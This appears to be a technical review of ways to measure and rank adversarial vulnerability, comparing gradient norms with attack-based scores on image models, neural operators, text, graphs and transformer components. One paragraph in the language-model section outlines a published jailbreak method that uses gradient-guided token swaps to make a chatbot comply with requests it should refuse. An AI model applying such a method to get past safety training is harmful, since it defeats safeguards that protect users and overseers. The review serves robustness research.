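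Much of the difference in the table between the average norms of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and Swin-B comes from how many images ten-step PGD succeeded on. Where PGD failed, the norm averaged 11.8 for ResNet-50 and 11.0 for Swin-B. Where it succeeded, the averages were 86.8 and 75.9, so the two models look fairly similar within each group. But PGD succeeded on 60% of images for ResNet-50 and only 41% for Swin-B. If it had succeeded on ResNet-50 as rarely as on Swin-B, and the norms within each group had stayed the same, ResNet-50's average would fall from 56.8 to about 42.4, which is three quarters of the way to Swin-B's. The images where PGD succeeded include those that the model misclassifies before any attack. The loss gradient tends to be large on these images, so the average norm partly measures clean accuracy.

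### Training a model only to have small gradients

The MIT researchers tested whether forcing gradients to be small makes a model robust, or whether small gradients merely accompany robustness. They trained a Swin-B on unperturbed photographs with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. This took five passes through the network per batch, compared with eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at three perturbation budgets.

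| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gradient penalty achieves 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at a perturbation size of 4/255, without training on any adversarial examples. Earlier attempts with similar penalties had performed much worse than adversarial training on ImageNet.

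The gap between the two methods is 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. It grows faster than the perturbation budget, as expected if the penalty controls the first-order effect but not all of the higher-order effects. However, the adversarial training used perturbations of 4/255, which gives that method an advantage at that budget. The researchers note that training with smaller perturbations might have widened the gaps at 1/255 and 2/255.

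A gradient penalty could easily lead a network to mask its gradients, but masking is an unlikely explanation for this result. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, and doubling the number of steps in its gradient-based attacks raised its success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Perturbations made on the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy, compared with about 54% for PGD run on the penalised network itself. If the penalised network's gradients had been misleading, the transferred perturbations would probably have reduced its accuracy further.

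In the same experiment, gradient norms failed to rank two models correctly. On 3,200 photographs, the average ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient was 0.31 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained network, although their robust accuracies differed by about 4.5 points. A stronger penalty raised the penalised network's robust accuracy to 52.48%, and on 1,000 photographs its gradients were slightly smaller on average than those of the adversarially trained network. Gradient norm would therefore rank the penalised network first, although its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than three points lower.

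Curvature at the clean image does not separate the two networks well either. The largest Hessian eigenvalue averaged 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with about a million for normal training. The difference appears only away from the clean image. Along the direction of a PGD perturbation, the gradient norm and the curvature rose faster in the penalised network. Its mean squared error in the linearity test with random perturbations was also more than twice as large. The researchers suggest that the penalised network may have overfitted to clean images, so that it looks as smooth as the adversarially trained one at the points where training measured its gradients. Using the gradient norm to compare models that were trained on it would have the same problem.

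The direction of the gradient can matter as well as its size. Robust networks tend to have large gradients along object edges, while normally trained networks tend to have them in flat regions of the image. Training a Swin-B to align its class gradients with image edges, with no penalty on their norm, gave 35.02% robust accuracy. This training may also have reduced the gradient norm indirectly, so the result does not prove that direction matters on its own.

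### Smooth activations and ReLU

The success of the gradient penalty depends on the activation function. The MIT researchers replaced the ReLU activations in a ResNet-50 with a smooth alternative, either GELU or SiLU, and trained each version with both methods. Robust accuracy is again measured under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
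|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU adds about 23 points of robust accuracy under the gradient penalty but only one point under adversarial training. Training with the penalty requires differentiating the gradient itself. A ReLU network's gradient jumps between linear regions, so following the slope of the penalty may not reduce the penalty.

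The experiment does not test whether gradient norms can rank ReLU networks. The penalised ReLU network lost most of its clean accuracy, which suggests that training failed, and a failed network is weak evidence of how well the norm ranks successful ones. The gradient norm ranked Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks, which also used ReLU, very well at a small budget.

### More than a thousand CIFAR-10 models

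A much broader comparison gives gradient norms less support. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues compared 1,344 CIFAR-10 models that differed in eight aspects of their training, including the architecture, the training method, the number of attack steps during training, the use of extra data, and whether training stopped early. They measured robust accuracy with ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, and computed every candidate measure on the training images.

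Their main target was the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on new test images. The norm of the input gradient had a Kendall's τ of −0.42 with this gap, so models with larger gradients tended to have smaller gaps. A small gap does not imply robustness, so this correlation does not show that large gradients make a model robust. A model that PGD fools on every training and test image has no robustness, yet its gap is 0. A model with 100% robust accuracy on training images and 50% on test images is far more robust, but has a gap of 50 points.

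This contrast between robust and fragile models can't be the whole explanation. When Kim and colleagues compared only models with similar losses on attacked training images, τ was still −0.35 on average, a stronger correlation than for any other measure they tried. Overfitting probably explains part of the correlation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, as training continued, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. A very small norm on training images may therefore mean that the loss is flatter around those images than elsewhere.

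Kim and colleagues also checked their findings on more than 100 models from RobustBench, including transformers, across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The input-gradient norm remained a reliable indicator of the gap on all three datasets. They could not fully analyse why, because they lacked details such as whether each model's training had stopped early. However, the check concerns overfitting, and a good indicator of overfitting may still rank models poorly by robustness.

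In an appendix, Kim and colleagues report how gradient norms and scores from finite perturbations correlate with robust accuracy on test images. These correlations show how well each measure ranks models by vulnerability. In the table, KL divergence measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, and the local Lipschitz estimate is the change in output per unit of perturbation. A useful measure of vulnerability should have a strongly negative τ in the last column.

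| Measure, computed on training images | τ with the gap | τ with test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm at the clean image | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Gradient norm at the PGD example | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| KL divergence between clean and attacked outputs | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Average loss on PGD examples | −0.78 | −0.58 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of −0.17 means that the clean gradient norm ranks about 58% of model pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Computing the gradient at the attacked image instead of the clean one raises this to 69%. The average loss under attack ranks about 79% of pairs correctly.

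The comparison somewhat favours the finite scores because they and the target accuracy both depend on PGD. A model whose gradients mislead PGD would look good on both. Measuring on training images may also hurt the clean gradient norm more than the other measures, since it behaves so differently on test images. Even so, the difference between 58% and 79% is large.

Most of the weak correlation also seems to come from the contrast between models trained with one attack step and models trained with ten. When two models differed only in this setting, the average τ was −0.74, so the one with the smaller gradient norm was usually more robust. Among models trained with the same number of steps, the average τ was 0.04. The spread around that average shows that the correlation was positive in one of the two groups, meaning that models with larger gradients tended to be more robust in that group.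 When two models differed only in whether training stopped early, the average τ was −0.09, so the gradient norm was little better than chance at predicting which was more robust.

This agrees with the ImageNet results. The gradient norm distinguishes models that differ greatly in robustness but is unreliable for choosing among models that are all moderately robust. Kim and colleagues warn against using a better score on such a measure to call one model superior to another.

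### A gradient score based on Fisher information

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose a more elaborate gradient score for comparing architectures without relying on a particular attack. Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives to class k, and gₖ the gradient of log pₖ with respect to the input. The Fisher information matrix is

F = Σ pₖ gₖgₖᵀ,

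with one term for each class. For a small perturbation δ, the KL divergence between the original and the perturbed output probabilities is approximately ½ δᵀFδ. The largest eigenvalue of F, written ‖F‖, therefore describes the most damaging direction under an ℓ2 budget.

Zhang and colleagues describe the score as second-order, because it gives the curvature of the KL divergence at δ = 0. But F contains only first derivatives of the model's outputs, all taken at x. With two classes and a margin m between their scores, it reduces to

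‖F‖ = p(1 − p)‖∇m‖²,

where p is the probability of either class. This is the squared gradient norm of the margin, weighted by the model's uncertainty. Like the norm of the loss gradient, it misses a threshold just beyond x and changes when someone multiplies the scores by a constant.

Zhang and colleagues rank four architectures theoretically, using bounds on how much each type of layer can amplify a change. They then compute the score on 500 CIFAR-10 images for versions trained on examples from the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack. The table compares the score with the success rates of CW and of 20-step PGD, using a budget of 8/255. A high average of ‖F‖ indicates vulnerability, while a high average of 1/‖F‖ indicates robustness.

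| Model, from least to most robust in theory | Average ‖F‖ | Average 1/‖F‖ | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| VGG-16 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14.29% | 55.95% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.39% | 96.97% |

The theoretical ranking agrees poorly with the experimental results in the table, although Zhang and colleagues call the two largely consistent. VGG-16 is second least robust in the theoretical ranking but most robust under both attacks, CW and PGD. ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, is most robust in the theoretical ranking but least robust under PGD. Kendall's τ between predicted vulnerability and attack success is 0 for CW and −0.33 for PGD.

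The computed scores do better. The average of ‖F‖ has a τ of 0.67 with CW success and 0.33 with PGD success. The average of 1/‖F‖, with its order reversed so that it also runs from robust to vulnerable, has values of 1 and 0.67. However, four models are far too few to establish a correlation. A random ordering would exactly match the attack's order one time in 24, and would differ on at most one pair one time in six. A simpler gradient-based estimate of the local Lipschitz constant ordered the models exactly as the average of ‖F‖ did, so the added complexity of ‖F‖ did not improve that ranking.

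Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks had been trained against a different attack. But PGD seems the better choice for a worst-case evaluation, because it succeeded more often than CW on every model and so comes closer to the true vulnerability. It also fooled three of the four models on about 89% to 97% of images, so those three have little robustness to rank.

The main experiments include no deliberately masked model, and both attacks use gradients. This matters for VGG-16, whose average 1/‖F‖ of nearly 100,000 means that the gradients were almost zero on at least some images. The model may be robust on those images, but very confident predictions or masking could produce the same value.

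The two versions of the score can contradict each other. For ResNet-18 on three datasets, the average of ‖F‖ ranked the model for medical images as the most vulnerable, while the average of 1/‖F‖ ranked it as the most robust. It was also the most robust to the CW attack, which succeeded on 37% of medical images, compared with 62% for CIFAR-100 and 95% for ImageNet. A few images can dominate either average, extremely confident ones in the case of 1/‖F‖ and uncertain ones in the case of ‖F‖. Computing the score from gradients for a ResNet-18 also took about three times as long as running the PGD attack.

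### Why the ranking depends on the budget

Finite-perturbation scores do not provide a single correct ranking either, because the order of two models can depend on the perturbation budget. Suppose model A's predictions flip at a distance of 2/255 for half of its inputs and 12/255 for the other half, while model B's predictions all flip at 6/255. At a budget of 4/255, A keeps 50% accuracy and B keeps 100%. At 8/255, A still has 50% accuracy and B has 0%.

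Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives a robustness curve, and the ranking of two networks changes wherever their curves cross. In the MIT researchers' ImageNet experiments, the Swin-B with the gradient penalty has slightly higher clean accuracy than the adversarially trained one (77.78% against 77.20%) but is already slightly behind at 1/255. The crossing is more pronounced on CIFAR-10, where they repeated the comparison with a type of ResNet-18. The penalised network had 77.74% clean accuracy against 69.81% for adversarial training, but at 8/255 its accuracy was 39.60% against 42.05%. An evaluator who expects attackers to use much smaller perturbations than 8/255 might therefore prefer the penalised network. The ranking can also change at larger budgets, as when the local linearity regulariser lost its lead over adversarial training on ImageNet at 16/255.

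RobustBench avoids the ambiguity by fixing the budget. In 2024, its standard setting for ImageNet was AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. This lets researchers compare results from different laboratories, but the leaderboard shows how each model performs at only one budget. Two models with neighbouring ranks could easily swap places at half or twice that budget.

An attack that searches for the smallest flipping perturbation, such as FAB, can recover the whole curve of robust accuracy against the budget ε. The robust accuracy at any ε is the number of correctly classified inputs whose flipping distance exceeds ε, divided by the total number of inputs. Running several such attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each input is safer. The distances can still be too large, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. If the attacks overestimate the distances more for one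 model than for another, they can create a false crossing between the models' curves or hide a real one.

An average gradient norm cannot reproduce a crossing between two models' curves. Its first-order prediction is the norm multiplied by ε, so the model with the larger norm looks more vulnerable at every budget. Dividing each input's margin by the norm of its margin gradient is more informative because it estimates a separate flipping distance for each input. The resulting curves can cross, although each distance is only a first-order estimate.

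## Which measure finds the weakest inputs, features and words?

Two models with the same robust accuracy can fail on different images. To repair a model, an evaluator needs to know which inputs, and which parts of each input, an attacker would exploit. The measures used for whole models also apply here, but an individual score can be far off because its errors are not averaged out over thousands of images.

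### Ranking inputs by the loss gradient

A bound on a model's steepest slope anywhere says nothing about which image is more vulnerable than another. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, therefore proposed comparing images by the norm of the loss gradient at each one. They assume an attack that takes a single small step, which raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the gradient. They also estimate the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify the image:

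(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖,

where ℓ₀ is the lowest loss at which the model gets that image wrong. The value of ℓ₀ is uncertain. With cross-entropy and ten classes, a rival can win as soon as the correct class's probability drops below ½ (a loss of 0.69), and some rival must have won once it drops below 1/10 (a loss of 2.30). For an image with loss 0.1 and gradient norm 5, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.44.

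Finlay and colleagues report that the comparison is also useful against general attacks. However, it can fail in simple cases. The table shows three inputs to a two-class model. The margin is linear around each input, so dividing it by its gradient norm gives the exact flipping distance.

| Quantity | Input A | Input B | Input C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Norm of the margin gradient | 1 | 4 | 4 |
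| Loss | 0.127 | 0.007 | 0.079 |
| Norm of the loss gradient | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Distance estimated from the loss | 4.8 | 25.6 | 2.0 |
| Actual flipping distance | 2 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

The loss gradient correctly ranks C as the weakest input but ranks B last, although B flips before A. The distance estimated from the loss has the same error. Cross-entropy is almost flat where the model is confident and steepens towards the decision boundary, so the gradient there understates the effect of a larger step.

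### Does a higher loss mean a larger gradient?

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, rank training images without computing any gradients. Their first method uses the difference d between the probability of the correct class and that of its strongest rival. Each image's budget in adversarial training is then

εᵢ = (8/255) · exp(αd),

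where α is a constant they tune. With α = 0.58, their choice for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, budgets run from about 4.5/255 for a confident mistake to about 14.3/255 for a confident correct answer. The idea is that robust images need larger perturbations to be useful in training.

They justify this by arguing that an attack with a fixed budget raises the loss more on images whose loss is already high. The argument relies on a lemma, which they credit to Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2017), that one input has a higher loss than another exactly when its gradient norm is larger. As they state it, the lemma requires only that the loss be a negative log-likelihood (such as cross-entropy) or a squared error.

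The lemma needs more than that. For two classes, the earlier formula for the norm of the loss gradient becomes, in terms of the loss,

‖∇ℓ‖ = (1 − e^(−ℓ)) · ‖∇m‖,

where m is the margin. The first factor does rise with the loss, but the second can differ between inputs. In the table, A has a higher loss than C and a smaller gradient. The lemma holds for two classes if the margin gradient has the same norm at every input, as in a linear model. Squared error needs a similar condition, because there ‖∇ℓ‖ = 2√ℓ · ‖∇f‖.

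With more than two classes, equal norms are not enough, because the loss gradient sums contributions from all the rival classes and these can cancel. Suppose the correct class has score 0.3 and two rivals have scores x and −x. At x = 0 the loss is about 0.91 and its gradient is zero, yet moving x by more than 0.3 in either direction flips the decision.

The conclusion about attacks may fail even where the lemma holds. A has both a higher loss and a larger gradient than B, but a perturbation of size 1 lowers both margins to 1, so the loss rises by 0.19 for A and 0.31 for B. The proof treats the first-order prediction as exact, but here curvature reverses the predicted order.

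The training method may work anyway, since it uses the probabilities directly. On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.92% to 54.16%. A second method, which sets budgets from the spread of the probabilities around that of the correct class, reached 54.08%. However, this second method ranks some images oddly. With ten classes and the paper's settings, it gives a budget of about 9.7/255 to an image that the model confidently misclassifies and 8/255 to one on which the model is completely undecided.

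These gains are weak evidence that either score ranks images correctly. The second method never sets a budget below 8/255, and the first sets a budget above 8/255 for every image the model classifies correctly, so larger budgets alone may explain some of the improvement. Fakorede and colleagues give no results for the same budgets assigned to images at random, which would separate the effect of larger budgets from the effect of the ranking. A direct test would compare each image's score with the smallest adversarial perturbation that several attacks find for it.

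### Ranking numerical features

Four recent studies rank individual features in different systems. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) trained small networks to detect phishing sites and network intrusions. Chowdhury and colleagues studied networks that approximate optimal power flow, the calculation that sets generator output on a grid. Wang and Liu attacked a language model that predicts the paths of vehicles. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked neural operators, networks that replace slow physical simulations.

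| Study | Perturbation | Ranking of features | Check against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajhans and Khawarey | All features together, by up to 0.3 standard deviations | Average absolute loss gradient | None |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | One electrical load at a time, by up to 0.5 units | Shapley values | Measured output change, if undetected |
| Wang and Liu | One feature of one nearby vehicle, by up to 10% | How often an attack chose the feature, and its effect | None independent of the attack |
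| Roy and colleagues | Between 1 and 10 of 102 inputs | Gradient norm for each input | Inputs chosen in successful attacks |

The phishing study ranks features by a gradient score that suits its ℓ∞ budget, but Rajhans and Khawarey compare this ranking only with how much each feature's Shapley-based attribution changed under attack. They say the two rankings overlap, although the features they name as having the largest gradients (such as insecure forms and the number of dashes) differ from those they name as having the least stable attributions (such as the share of external resource links). Perturbing only the top-ranked features and measuring the loss of accuracy would have been a better test.

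Their finite-perturbation results have a separate problem. At a budget of 0.3, accuracy on phishing sites fell to 0.30 under FGSM but only to about 0.72 under PGD, which should be the stronger attack. They attribute this to PGD projecting inputs back into the budget. A simpler explanation is that their PGD takes ten steps of 0.01, so it can move a feature by at most 0.1 from its original value.

In the power-flow study, the features with the highest Shapley values were often not the most vulnerable. On the largest grid, with 198 inputs, only 20% to 25% of the features in the top 10% by Shapley value were also in the top 10% by measured effect. On the smallest grid, with 44 inputs, the overlap was between 20% and 60%, depending on the detector.

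Differences in how far each feature can move undetected could explain the mismatch in rankings, even without nonlinearity. For each load, Chowdhury and colleagues searched for the largest change that an anomaly detector would miss and measured the output at that point, so every feature had its own budget. Suppose a linear function has one feature with slope 3 that can move by 0.1 before it is detected, and another with slope 1 that can move by 0.5. Their effects are 0.3 and 0.5, so ranking by slope alone gives the wrong order. Dividing each Shapley value by a measure of detectability raised the overlap to between 70% and 75% on the largest grid.

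Wang and Liu attacked Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, using differential evolution, which repeatedly combines and modifies candidate perturbations and keeps the more damaging ones. They did not use gradients because an attacker without access to a model's internals cannot compute them, and because the model receives numbers as text. Changing one feature by at most 10% raised the error in a vehicle's predicted position four seconds ahead from 0.70 to 0.90 metres. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect.

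The attack most often changed the speeds of vehicles in front and the distances to some neighbouring vehicles. This ranking comes from changes the attack actually made, but the budget may favour features with large values. A 10% change moves a speed of 30 metres per second by 3, but a sideways speed of 0.2 by only 0.02. The search was also small, with five candidates and around ten rounds, so it may have missed some vulnerable features.

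### Why concentration matters for sparse attacks

A sparse attack changes at most k inputs, as when an attacker controls only a few sensors. If each changed input can move by up to ε, the largest first-order change in a single output is ε times the sum of the k largest absolute gradient entries. For k = 1, this is ε times the largest absolute entry. It becomes ε times the ℓ1 norm only when the attacker can change every input.

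Suppose model A has one input with slope 5 and 99 with slope 0.05, while model B has 100 inputs with slope 1. B's gradient is larger in both the ℓ1 norm (100 against 9.95) and the ℓ2 norm (10 against about 5). But an attacker who can change only one input, by ε = 0.1, can move A's output by 0.5 and B's by only 0.1. A remains more vulnerable until the attacker can change six inputs.

Roy and colleagues describe concentration with an effective perturbation dimension. Let sᵢ be the norm of the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to input i. Then

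d_eff = (s₁ + s₂ + …)² / (s₁² + s₂² + …).

It equals 1 if a single input has all the sensitivity, and the number of inputs if all of them are equally sensitive. It is about 3.9 for A and 100 for B.

They tested four neural operators that predict pressure and flow in a heat exchanger from 102 inputs: the inlet speed and temperature, and 100 values of heat flux along the wall. The attacker could set the chosen inputs to any value within one standard deviation of their training averages. An attack succeeded if the predicted field changed by more than 30%. The last three columns give success rates on 310 test cases.

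| Network | Average sᵢ | d_eff | 1 input | 3 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 0.0003 | 1.02 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 0.0008 | 4.35 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| NOMAD | 0.0022 | 31.32 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |
| MIMONet | 0.0023 | 31.93 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |

With one changed input, the network with the smallest average gradient norm is the easiest to attack. Kendall's τ with the attack success rate is −0.67 for the average norm and 0.67 for d_eff, where a low d_eff counts as vulnerable. With ten changed inputs, τ is 0 for both. Four networks are too few for firm conclusions, and NOMAD and MIMONet are nearly tied in several columns.

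Combining the average sᵢ with d_eff explains the results for one input better. The sum of the squares of the sᵢ cannot exceed the largest sᵢ times their sum, so the largest is at least the sum divided by d_eff. Multiplying each average by 102 to get the sum, then dividing by d_eff, gives minimum values for the largest sᵢ of 0.030 for POD-DeepONet, 0.019 for S-DeepONet, 0.0073 for MIMONet and 0.0072 for NOMAD, the same order as the success rates. This calculation works only if the reported numbers are averages, but Roy and colleagues label them as averages in one table and as the ℓ2 norm of all the sᵢ in another.

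Curvature is probably not the main reason for the reversal, since Roy and colleagues report a linearisation error below 8% for changes of one standard deviation. The average norm fails mostly because it does not match a budget of one input. For larger budgets, the concentration of sensitivity in a few inputs limits how much an attacker can gain by changing more of them. POD-DeepONet has almost no sensitivity beyond one input, so the attack success rate barely rises. Roy and colleagues add that its output can only combine 32 fixed patterns, which they think caps the error. S-DeepONet has about four sensitive inputs, and the attack success rate jumps when the attacker can change three.

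The gradient also identified the weak inputs within some networks. In S-DeepONet, the correlation between an input's sensitivity and how often successful attacks chose it was 0.99. It was 0.57 for NOMAD and 0.50 for MIMONet. For the heat-flux inputs of POD-DeepONet it was −0.47, but their sensitivities were practically zero, so the search was using inputs that made no difference to fill the number it was allowed. How often an attack chooses an input is only a rough measure of the damage the input can cause.

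These attacks used differential evolution. In a separate comparison on POD-DeepONet, differential evolution succeeded on 34% of cases at every sparsity level, whereas PGD succeeded on 6% with one input and 0% with three. An attacker allowed to change up to three inputs can change just one, so PGD's fall from 6% to 0% must be a failure of the search. PGD did better on NOMAD with ten inputs, succeeding on 82% of cases against 66% for differential evolution, so neither attack alone is a reliable reference for ranking.

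### Ranking words

A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Replacing a word makes the input jump from one embedding to another, and the points between them do not correspond to any word. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, which an attacker cannot make by editing the text.

The gradient norm at a word is therefore a poor predictor of how much replacing that word can change the loss. Suppose the loss gradient is (4, 0) at one word and (1, 1) at another. Each word has one acceptable replacement, which shifts the embedding by (0, 1) for the first word and (1, 1) for the second. The gradient norms are 4 and 1.4, but the predicted changes in the loss are 0 and 2.

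Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) avoid this problem in *HotFlip*, an attack that they applied mainly to single characters. They score each possible replacement by its first-order prediction,

(new embedding − old embedding) · ∇ℓ.

One backward pass gives the scores for every replacement at every position. The direction is now correct, but the prediction can still be far off because the jump is long and the gradient may change along the way.

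*TextFooler*, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ranks words by realised changes in the model's output. It deletes each word in turn, records how far the probability of the predicted class falls, and then tries synonyms for the words with the largest effects. A 200-word review needs about 200 evaluations before the first substitution. Deletion is also a different edit from substitution. Removing "not" from "the plot is not dull" may change the output greatly, but "not" has no close synonym for an attacker to substitute. HotFlip therefore estimates the effect of the substitution the attacker will make, while TextFooler's ranking measures the exact effect of deletion.

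Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared search methods in *Searching for a Search Method* while keeping the permitted replacements fixed. The word orderings they tested included ranking by the effect of deleting each word, by the effect of replacing it with an "unknown" marker, and by gradient, as well as random order. They recommend a greedy attack with word ranking when time is short or the text is long, and otherwise a broader search that keeps several candidate texts at once. A greedy attack measures each substitution before accepting it, so a bad ranking mainly causes it to waste evaluations and change more words than necessary.

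Gradients and deletion agree to some extent. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) scored words in recurrent networks, an older type of language model, by their gradients, by the effect of leaving out each word in turn, and by their attention weights, which show how heavily the network draws on each word. Gradients agreed more closely than attention with the leave-one-out scores, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) about 0.2 higher on average. The study was about explanations and did not test which ranking led to more successful attacks.

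Results from newer language models support using gradients to shortlist changes, then choosing among them by running the model and measuring the loss. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) searches for a string of text that makes a chatbot comply with requests it should refuse. At each step, the attack uses gradients to shortlist replacements for every position in the string. It then runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist and keeps the replacement with the lowest loss. The attack made the chatbot Vicuna produce the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases, while two methods that optimise continuous values before converting them to text never succeeded.

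Deletion and gradient rankings both score single words, so they miss combinations such as "never fails", the example from Kang and colleagues.

### Ranking edges in a graph

A graph neural network classifies items partly by the links between them, such as citations between papers. It reads the links from a table with a 1 where a link is present and a 0 where it is absent. An attacker can add or remove a link but cannot weaken it slightly, so the gradient again measures the effect of a change that the attacker cannot make.

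Suppose the output is 1 − e^(−5a) + 0.2b, where a and b are two edges, both present. The gradient is larger for b (0.2) than for a (0.03), but removing a lowers the output by 0.99, while removing b lowers it by only 0.2. The gradient for a is small because the effect of a has saturated by the time the edge is fully present.

For this reason, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, replaced plain gradients with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path and multiply that average by the change in the input. The path runs from an empty graph to the current one for scoring removals, and between the current graph and one with every possible edge for scoring additions. Integrated gradients give 0.99 for a and 0.2 for b in the example, as the path identity implies when the edges do not interact. In their experiments, attacks using integrated gradients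 were more effective than those using plain gradients.

Measuring every edge directly would be more accurate but slow, since a graph with 2,000 nodes has about two million possible edges. Integrated gradients score all of them with a few dozen gradient computations. But when edges interact, the scores no longer equal the effects of single removals. For example, the earlier function a + b − ab equals 1 when either edge is present. With both present, each edge gets a score of ½, although removing just one leaves the output at 1.

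## Which measure finds the weakest internal components and weights?

An attacker or a hardware fault can also alter a model's intermediate results or stored weights. A large language model has billions of both, so running the model once for each usually takes too much computation. Researchers therefore often use gradients to shortlist internal parts, and several have checked those rankings against the measured effects of changing the parts.

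### Activation patching and attribution patching

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads add information from other tokens, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately, adds its own output. A component's activation is the number or list of numbers it produces on a particular prompt.

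Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different prompt and measures how the output changes. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses prompt pairs such as "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" and "City: Beijing, Country: China". If copying one neuron's activation from the Beijing prompt makes the model much less likely to answer "Spain" on the Barcelona prompt, that neuron matters for the answer.

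Let a be the component's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the other prompt, and L the loss on the original answer. The effect of patching is

L(a′) − L(a),

with all later layers recomputed. This is the realised change for the perturbation δ = a′ − a. Attribution patching estimates it with the first-order prediction

(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a.

Activation patching needs one forward pass per component for every pair of prompts, after the runs that record the activations. Attribution patching covers all components with two forward passes and one backward pass. The difference can be very large because each neuron is tested separately at each token. The language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

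Both methods take δ from a second prompt instead of searching for the worst case. The attribution score also differs from a gradient norm, because a component with a very large gradient scores zero if its activation is the same on both prompts.

### Components that attribution patching misses

Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching can give an important component a score close to zero for two reasons, saturated attention and cancellation.

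An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The weight depends on how well a "query" from the current token matches a "key" from the earlier one. If only one key changes, its weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z measures how strong its match is relative to the others. Suppose z is 8 and patching lowers it to −2. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, but the gradient at z = 8 predicts a fall of only 0.003 because the curve is nearly flat there.

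The correction recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

Cancellation occurs when a component has opposite effects on the output along different paths. Suppose its direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect, through a later layer, is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.999 = 0.001, which is a hundred times too small.

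Kramár and colleagues handle this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.001. Dividing the sum by 11 instead of 12, to allow for the component's own layer, gives 0.092. It is a coincidence that this is so close to the true value of 0.10, but the component no longer ranks near the bottom.

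They checked this explanation on the three neurons whose rankings GradDrop corrected most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which implies heavy cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have occurred between indirect paths.

Exact patching of single components misses interactions, as do one-at-a-time tests of input features. For example, a later component may compensate for the one that changed.

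### How well the two rankings agree

To compare methods, Kramár and colleagues used each one to rank the components, patched the components in that order, and counted the forward passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. If the three most important components have estimated ranks of 1, 2 and 50, finding all three takes 50 passes, compared with 3 for a perfect ranking. An unimportant component near the top adds only one pass, so ranking an important component too low is the worse error.

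On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching beat every alternative tested, including patching random groups of components. AtP\*, the version with both corrections, did even better on single prompt pairs. Results for finding 90% of the most important components, instead of all of them, showed that only a small minority were badly ranked. The method was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated.

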